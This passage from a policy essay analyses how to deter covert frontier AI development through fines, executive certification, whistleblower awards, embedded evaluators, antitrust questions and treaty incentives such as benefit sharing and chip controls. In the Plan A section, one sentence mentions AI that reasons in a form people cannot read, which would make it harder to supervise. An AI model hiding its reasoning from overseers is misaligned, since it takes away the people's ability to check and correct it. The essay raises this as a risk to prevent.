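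The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. American criminal and civil penalties made up $4.3 billion of this, and the company spent much more buying back cars, compensating owners and paying for environmental projects.

Suppose that cheating saved €300 a car, or €3.3 billion in all. By Becker's rule, a €30 billion penalty should deter if the chance of discovery is above 11%. The managers may have thought the chance was lower, but they also had reason to expect a much smaller penalty. Volkswagen told a German court in 2016 that the largest American fine for a comparable violation had been the $100 million that Hyundai and Kia paid over about 1.1 million vehicles. If the managers feared nothing worse than that, cheating would have been profitable even if discovery was certain.

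The first few penalties under the AI laws will shape expectations in the same way. A regulator that intends to impose severe fines should publish how it will calculate them before it needs to impose one, because an unexpected fine punishes the first offender without having deterred it.

Road tests caught Volkswagen because they measured the cars that customers drove. AI regulators can do the same by testing the model that a company sells instead of the one it submits for approval. This check does not cover models that the company never releases.

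### Taking away licences and holding managers liable

Volkswagen confessed under the threat of losing permission to sell cars. A ban on sales can cost a company far more than a fine. If a regulator stopped Anthropic's sales for three months, the company would lose about $17 billion in revenue, eleven times the maximum EU fine calculated earlier. The European Commission can already order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

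Companies may doubt that a government would switch off a model that its hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on. A more believable threat would be to suspend permission to train or release the next model while leaving existing ones on sale. The government could also take away what a company gained by breaking the limit. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete algorithms it had developed with customers' photos. A government could likewise make a frontier developer delete a forbidden model, although that would achieve less if the model had already helped to build its successor.

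Shareholders pay a company's fines, and the manager who chose to cheat may have left by then. Managers fear prison more than company fines. American courts sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years for their part in the company's emissions fraud. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. An AI law could require an executive to certify every quarter that the company has declared all its large training runs. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer pays the penalty, not its executives. Personal penalties would work only if the company could not reimburse them. The certificate should also state how the executive checked that all runs were declared, or managers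 will avoid finding out about undeclared ones.

Mandatory insurance could lead insurers to inspect AI developers, since an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to check its customers. In the American nuclear industry, each reactor site carries $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors contribute to a common fund of about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. AI developers with a similar fund would have reason to report a reckless rival. But no private fund could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries AI researchers. Insurers also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance is better suited to preventing carelessness than to deterring covert projects.

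### Getting insiders to talk

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

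These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sets up a secret training run may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill.

Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal does not compensate them if their shares lose value when the violation becomes public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and paid one person $279 million in 2023. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is little to an engineer with millions of dollars in stock. Ten percent of a $1.5 billion fine would be $150 million. Where fines are low, the government would have to fund large awards from another source, such as a levy on developers.

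An award can matter even if it makes each employee only slightly more likely to report a breach. Suppose 500 employees know about one, and an award raises each one's yearly chance of reporting it from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand (the two rates used earlier for leaks). The chance that at least one of them reports it in a given year then rises from 5% to 39%. Awards would also attract false claims, but an agency can wait to pay until it has proved a violation.

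Competition authorities encourage cartel members to confess by waiving the fine for the first to come forward. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.9 billion for colluding on prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

A cartel has several members who could confess, but one company can run a covert AI project alone. An offer of leniency for confessing would therefore need to extend to the company's chip suppliers, cloud provider and managers. Suppose a manager gains 2 by keeping quiet, would lose 10 if caught, and thinks there is a 10% chance of discovery. The expected loss is only 1, so the manager does better by keeping quiet. If the manager also thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague will confess first, the total chance of punishment rises to 37% and the expected loss to 3.7, so reporting looks better. A company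 that confesses should still have to give up the forbidden model. Otherwise, it could break the limit, profit from the model and then confess to avoid punishment.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September 2026 essay called for slower AI development. Its first proposal was to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, so that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

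Embedded evaluators could see what satellites and chip records miss, including models that no customer uses and forbidden runs on declared chips. They would also make it easier to clear an innocent company. If they raised the chance of catching a company that cheats in the forum example from 50% to 80%, and cut the chance of punishing an honest company from 6% to 3%, any fine between 0.58 and 9.33 would work. A company could still hide a separate site from the evaluators.

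Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. Evaluators who find a breach need the power to stop it, or a regulator who will act quickly on their report.

Evaluators also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to the plan, points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also claims that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for a large contract has a reason not to accuse it.

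An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit on particles, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI regulators could collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators themselves.

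In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model developers and private inspectors who copy whichever behaviour has been most profitable. In the model, if inspectors earn money only by catching unsafe developers, developers behave well when inspectors work hard. The inspectors then earn little and reduce their effort, and unsafe behaviour returns. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government therefore needs another way to discover what they missed, such as occasional repeat audits.

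### When developers need rules at all

Han had helped start this line of modelling four years earlier. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, proposed studying an AI race in which teams either follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. They published results with Francisco Santos in 2020, in *To Regulate or Not*. In the model, a team that skips precautions develops s times as fast, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has won. Teams gradually copy the more successful strategy.

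Two teams are competing for a prize that is much larger than anything they earn on the way. Skipping precautions makes a team s times as fast but has a probability p of ending in disaster. The teams do better collectively by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/s, but careful behaviour spreads without rules only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

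| Chance of disaster | What teams do without rules | What is best for the teams together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Regulation improves the teams' results only in the middle row. In the top row it slows useful work, and in the bottom row it is unnecessary. These thresholds would be poor guides for frontier AI, because the model counts only the developers' own winnings. If a disaster also harmed the public, rules would be justified at a much lower risk than 33%. When the prize is far off and teams get most of their income along the way, a government in the model would sometimes do better to encourage risk-taking.

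A 2021 paper by Han and colleagues compares punishing careless teams with rewarding careful ones. Punishment can suppress useful innovation when the danger is low. In several scenarios, rewards speed up careful teams without that side effect. In a further paper from 2022, teams can sign a voluntary safety commitment, and only signatories who break it are punished. For a short race, this gives good results at every level of risk considered, so a regulator would not need to know the exact danger in advance.

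The original agenda also describes a policy of "first carrot, then stick", which had outperformed rewards or punishments alone in general models of cooperation. The authority rewards compliance while it is rare, then switches to punishing violations once most players comply. This keeps the policy affordable because there are few players to reward at the start and few to punish later.

### When antitrust law punishes restraint

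American law can also penalise companies for slowing down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic and the other three companies, alleging an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

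The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to produce less, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts might treat an agreement to slow development as the first kind. Joint safety research would be easier to defend in court if each company still set its own timetable.

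Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

Antitrust penalties for a joint slowdown can be large. If a court decided that the slowdown had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5% for ten million subscribers, the damages would be $10 million a month. Antitrust law triples damages, to $30 million a month, or $360 million a year. The Sherman Act also allows criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company, a hundred times SB 53's maximum, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar conspiracies. In the forum model, legal risk makes membership less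 valuable. If it lowers that value by 0.10, the highest fine that honest companies would accept falls from 4.67 to 3.00.

The conflict is sharpest over enforcement. To enforce a voluntary slowdown, companies would have to share information about their progress and agree on a punishment for any company that didn't comply. Secret cartels use the same methods, so the better the companies enforce their agreement, the more it resembles a cartel.

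Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

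Most competition experts oppose an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the companies of "moat-digging", or seeking protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two officials from the previous administration, see no need for an exemption either. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. Most of the specialists on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

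Others worry that uncertainty about antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only models already on sale, possibly because of antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies are now consulting on new guidelines.

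Agency guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and for warnings about attacks or dangerous model behaviour. The agencies issued a similar statement on sharing information about cyber threats in 2014. Guidance would do less for an agreement about speed, because it does not stop private lawsuits like the September case. An exemption passed by Congress could stop them, but it would also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out.

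Companies avoid most of this antitrust risk if a regulator sets the limit and each company simply obeys it. They may even lobby for the limit together, since American courts generally protect companies from antitrust claims over joint petitions to the government. Embedded evaluators also raise few antitrust problems, as long as each company hires them separately and they do not pass one company's plans to another.

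## Making it worth more to join and comply

Fines, sanctions and the threat of a renewed race make a breach worth less once somebody discovers it. A treaty can also change the underlying incentives by raising the payoff from mutual compliance (C) or lowering the payoff from cheating alone (T).

In Gan's example, with C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0 (the payoff when both race), the monitoring needed is proportional to ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], or 0.38. If T falls to 2.8, it drops to ln(1.8/1.5), or 0.18, so inspectors need about half as many findings per month. The next table shows the effect of changing each payoff in turn by the same amount, with a response window of 12 months.

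| Change | Chance of discovery needed | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.032 |
| T falls from 3.2 to 2.8 | 17% | 0.015 |
| C rises from 2.5 to 2.9 | 14% | 0.012 |
| R falls from 1.0 to 0.6 | 27% | 0.026 |

Raising C helps most, and it also makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. Lowering R helps least and can backfire. If R fell to 0.6, it would be no higher than S, the payoff from staying paused while the other side cheats, so the threat to resume development would no longer be believable.

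### Sharing services and revenue

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that leading AI countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They could offer any of these only to countries that join a safety agreement, which would raise C.

How well such benefits deter cheating depends on when members receive them. Suppose the benefits are worth 0.3. If they arrive during the pause, a secret cheat collects them too, so the payoff from cheating (T) rises along with the payoff from complying (C), and the monitoring needed falls by only 14%. If they arrive at the end, and only for members who have not been caught cheating or seen breaking out, C alone rises and the monitoring needed falls by 48%.

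However, governments may not believe promises of later payment. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. Even if a government sees only a 50% chance of receiving the later payment, the monitoring needed falls by 25%, which is still better than paying during the pause. Members could make the promise more believable by putting the money into a fund at the start. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a refunding scheme meant to give countries a reason to join climate treaties, comply with them and stay in them.

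Sharing can also reduce the prize for winning a race. In the RAND example with a shared harm of 1, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2, and a country does better by accelerating alone (6.6) than by mutual restraint (6). If the winner gave 2 of its 10 to the loser, the payoff for accelerating alone (T) would fall to 5.8 and the payoff for holding back alone (S) would rise from 3.4 to 4.2. The payoffs for mutual restraint (C) and mutual racing (R) would stay the same, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. But the winner would have to pay after it had won, when nobody could force it to. Each country would need to think there was at least a 75% chance that the other would keep its word. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Shares that a country already holds are more reassuring than a promise, although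 a winning government could still seize them.

Money and finished services are safer to share than chips or training methods. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Services have a different drawback. A provider that can switch them off can punish violations, but other countries then have less reason to rely on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and similar economies face risks well beyond technological dependence, and recommends that they use public procurement to build their own industries. A treaty could ease the fear of being cut off by allowing members to withdraw a service only by joint decision after a proven breach.

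Benefits help most when they go to the country with the most reason to cheat. If the leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement in Gan's model lasts only until month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader gave up 0.1 to provide the follower with benefits worth 0.1 for as long as both complied, the agreement would last until about month 16, by Gan's formulas.

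### One international project

Rival countries could also build frontier AI together and give up their separate programmes. The payoff from cooperating (C) would rise because they would share the costs and the results. The payoff from breaking the agreement (T) would fall if the joint project held most of the world's AI chips, since a country that left would have few to build with. But a departing country's scientists would take what they had learned with them, so a member with hidden chips would gain more by leaving.

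The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. The partnership would make its members less dependent on American and Chinese AI. But unless it also accepted a limit, it would add a competitor to the race, which makes a catastrophe more likely in the NBER model.

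The main objection to a single project is that whoever ran it would control the strongest AI in the world, with no competitor to hold them back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests safeguards for a project run by the US government. They include a board with the legal power to block the training of a new model, specialist auditors, a way for staff to dissent anonymously, and plans for responding to an attempted power grab from inside.

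An international project could go further by giving rival governments seats on the board, so that none could use the AI against the others. But the American board would get its authority from Congress, and no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. If both countries had a veto, either could also block urgent safety decisions. A joint project therefore probably needs more trust than a mutual pause, and would be a poor first step.

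### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, almost anyone could see how companies develop frontier AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would open the code, experiments and training methods to the public but keep the weights of finished models inside the data centres. It would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to leave, and the public could see it leaving.

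This lowers T for a company that breaks the rules on declared chips, because competitors could immediately copy any better method it found. The AI Futures Project gives the example of AI that reasons in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think this would make AI harder to supervise, but each company has a reason to develop it in case a rival does. No company would gain a lead by developing it if everyone could see and copy the work.

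Publication also makes breaches easier to find. An evaluator at METR writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that outsiders could simply check whether a company was following a rule. The evaluator also acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. An American government might therefore prefer no deal to one that requires publication.

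Covert projects could read the published research too. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47% if only people inside secure sites could see the research, and 14% under the tightest security. If algorithms became ten times as efficient through a series of equal improvements, a covert project that copied 67% of those improvements would make its algorithms 4.7 times as efficient, compared with 1.4 times if it copied 14%.

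The AI Futures Project replies that algorithms are very hard to keep secret anyway, and it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Even with algorithms 4.7 times as efficient, it could do only about 16% as much as those laboratories. This is a good answer if inspectors can find most of the chips, but publishing the research would be a serious mistake if they can't.

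### Matched safety research

A treaty could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research during a pause. In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the follower learned as fast as the leader, the chance of a catastrophe with a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan then applies this cut to the worked example, where the risk under mutual restraint falls from 10% to 6.8% and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The agreement can now work with a response window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The change still helps even if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by as much as 27%.

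However, Gan assumes that the extra research makes only mutual restraint safer. A country that broke the agreement would still keep what it had learned. If the research reduced the risk by about a third in every outcome, T would rise to 3.5 and R to 1.4. The agreement would then need a window of 12.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so it could never begin.

That is a reason not to count on safety research to hold an agreement together. It doesn't justify withholding the research, which would make a catastrophe less likely whether or not the countries signed. The research most likely to help an agreement last is the kind that is useful mainly during a pause, such as better ways to test and supervise existing models.

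### Defences that leave less to win

Countries can also make a rival's lead less useful by fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them, improving their protection against engineered diseases, and hiding or moving their nuclear forces. This lowers T for the rival and raises S for the defender. Gan shows how much these defenses could matter when two equally capable countries pause together and a cheater needs a lead of a certain length to win decisively.

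| Lead needed to win decisively | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Cannot start |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

Partial defences can cause a problem, though, by removing a country's incentive to resume development when it discovers a breach. In Gan's main example, a successful cheat takes all the strategic control, worth 4. Suppose defences let the other country keep one eighth of it, or 0.5. After allowing for the 20% risk of catastrophe, T falls to 2.8 and S rises from 0.6 to 1.0. S now equals R, so the other country gains nothing by resuming development.

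If defences preserve more than about 22% of control, T falls below C, so cheating is worse than complying even if nobody notices. Between 12.5% and about 22%, cheating is still tempting, but the threat to resume development is no longer believable. In that range, a treaty would need a different penalty, such as cutting off the cheater's chip supply.

Rivals can share some defences. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data that helps them avoid satellite collisions. AI for finding software flaws is riskier to share because attackers can use it too, but governments could share the fixes without sharing the tool.

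### Getting outsiders to join

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial action, all at the same time. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did none of these. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was about 30 percentage points above its target in 2005.

The Montreal Protocol did much better, partly because of its trade rules. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members from January 1990. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to sell, until most had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. *Earth stewardship* describes this kind of change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Richer members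 also helped poorer ones pay for compliance. India had planned to expand production and at first refused to join, but it joined in 1992, after members set up a fund.

The same effect could occur with AI. Suppose a country's AI industry earns 10 units from customers spread evenly around the world. Joining would cost it 3 units in lost earnings from forbidden work and 0.5 for monitoring, while staying out would cost it all its sales to members. Joining is the better choice once members make up more than 35% of the market. Each new member raises that share, which gives the next country more reason to join.

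A small state might still stay out. If its industry earns 1, it gives up only 0.3 in forbidden work, but monitoring could still cost it 0.5, so it would join only once members made up more than 80% of the market. If richer members paid for the monitoring, 30% would be enough. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. It proposes that the founding members do the expensive early work, share later costs and give new members access to supervised chips.

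As more countries join, staying out can also become more profitable, because anyone who wants to avoid the limits has fewer places to go. MIRI worries that members would secretly move research to non-member countries, and that even a few leading researchers could greatly help a project there. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans kept manufacturers from moving to non-member countries while still selling to members. MIRI's proposed treaty would similarly ban AI services from non-members. But a laboratory trying to build superintelligence may not need customers, so the treaty would also deny non-members chips and chipmaking equipment. It would forbid members' citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work.

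Trade measures may work less well for AI than they did for the Montreal Protocol. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that reasonable substitutes for the banned chemicals existed and that most countries expected to gain from the treaty. A country that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive lead has no substitute for it.

Barrett also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. They can work between large economies when the rules allow them and both sides value membership. In 2003 the United States dropped its steel tariffs shortly before the European Union was due to retaliate against products such as Florida citrus fruit, as World Trade Organization rules permitted. The rest of the world seems much less likely to cut off trade with either the United States or China over AI. MIRI therefore treats both countries as essential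 members, along with the key chip suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

### The danger of stockpiled chips

Davidson's objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the same chips that give countries a reason to join could let AI advance much faster if the deal collapsed. In the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. It would therefore run 25 times as fast in 2033, when a year of progress could take two weeks, and about 600 times as fast in 2040, when it could take less than a day. Developers could also immediately use published algorithms that the treaty had banned.

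A stockpile like this raises T because a cheat might win before anyone could respond. It also lowers R because a race would be more dangerous. If Gan's 12-month response window shrank 25-fold, deterring cheating would require 0.8 findings a month, about 14 times as many as the two countries would pay for.

Davidson's speeds are probably too high. A reader of the cross-posted version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take time no matter how many chips a developer has. If a tenth of the work could not be sped up and the rest went at Davidson's speeds, a year's work would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five in 2040. That is slower than Davidson fears, but still far too fast for a treaty that relies on having months to respond.

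Plan A would let each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within reach of the other. The chips would also stop working without regular messages from the rival. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Each country would also keep a protected reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal, so China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

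The arrangement also makes membership less attractive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that a government could destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to the treaty, for example because its own economy depended on them less. Experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of Plan A's authors replied that the arrangement would still be much better than no agreement. Even if that is true for the world as a whole, each government has to be convinced that the deal is safe enough for its own country to sign.

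Davidson leans towards the reverse, at least at first, which would mean stopping chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. The resulting AI might be harder to supervise than AI that improves mainly through more compute. Covert projects would also have better algorithms to steal, though developers could favour ones that work well only on very large numbers of chips. Davidson mainly argues that this choice is easier to undo. Governments could allow more chips later if they needed them, but they would struggle to persuade people to destroy data centres that much of the economy had come to depend on.
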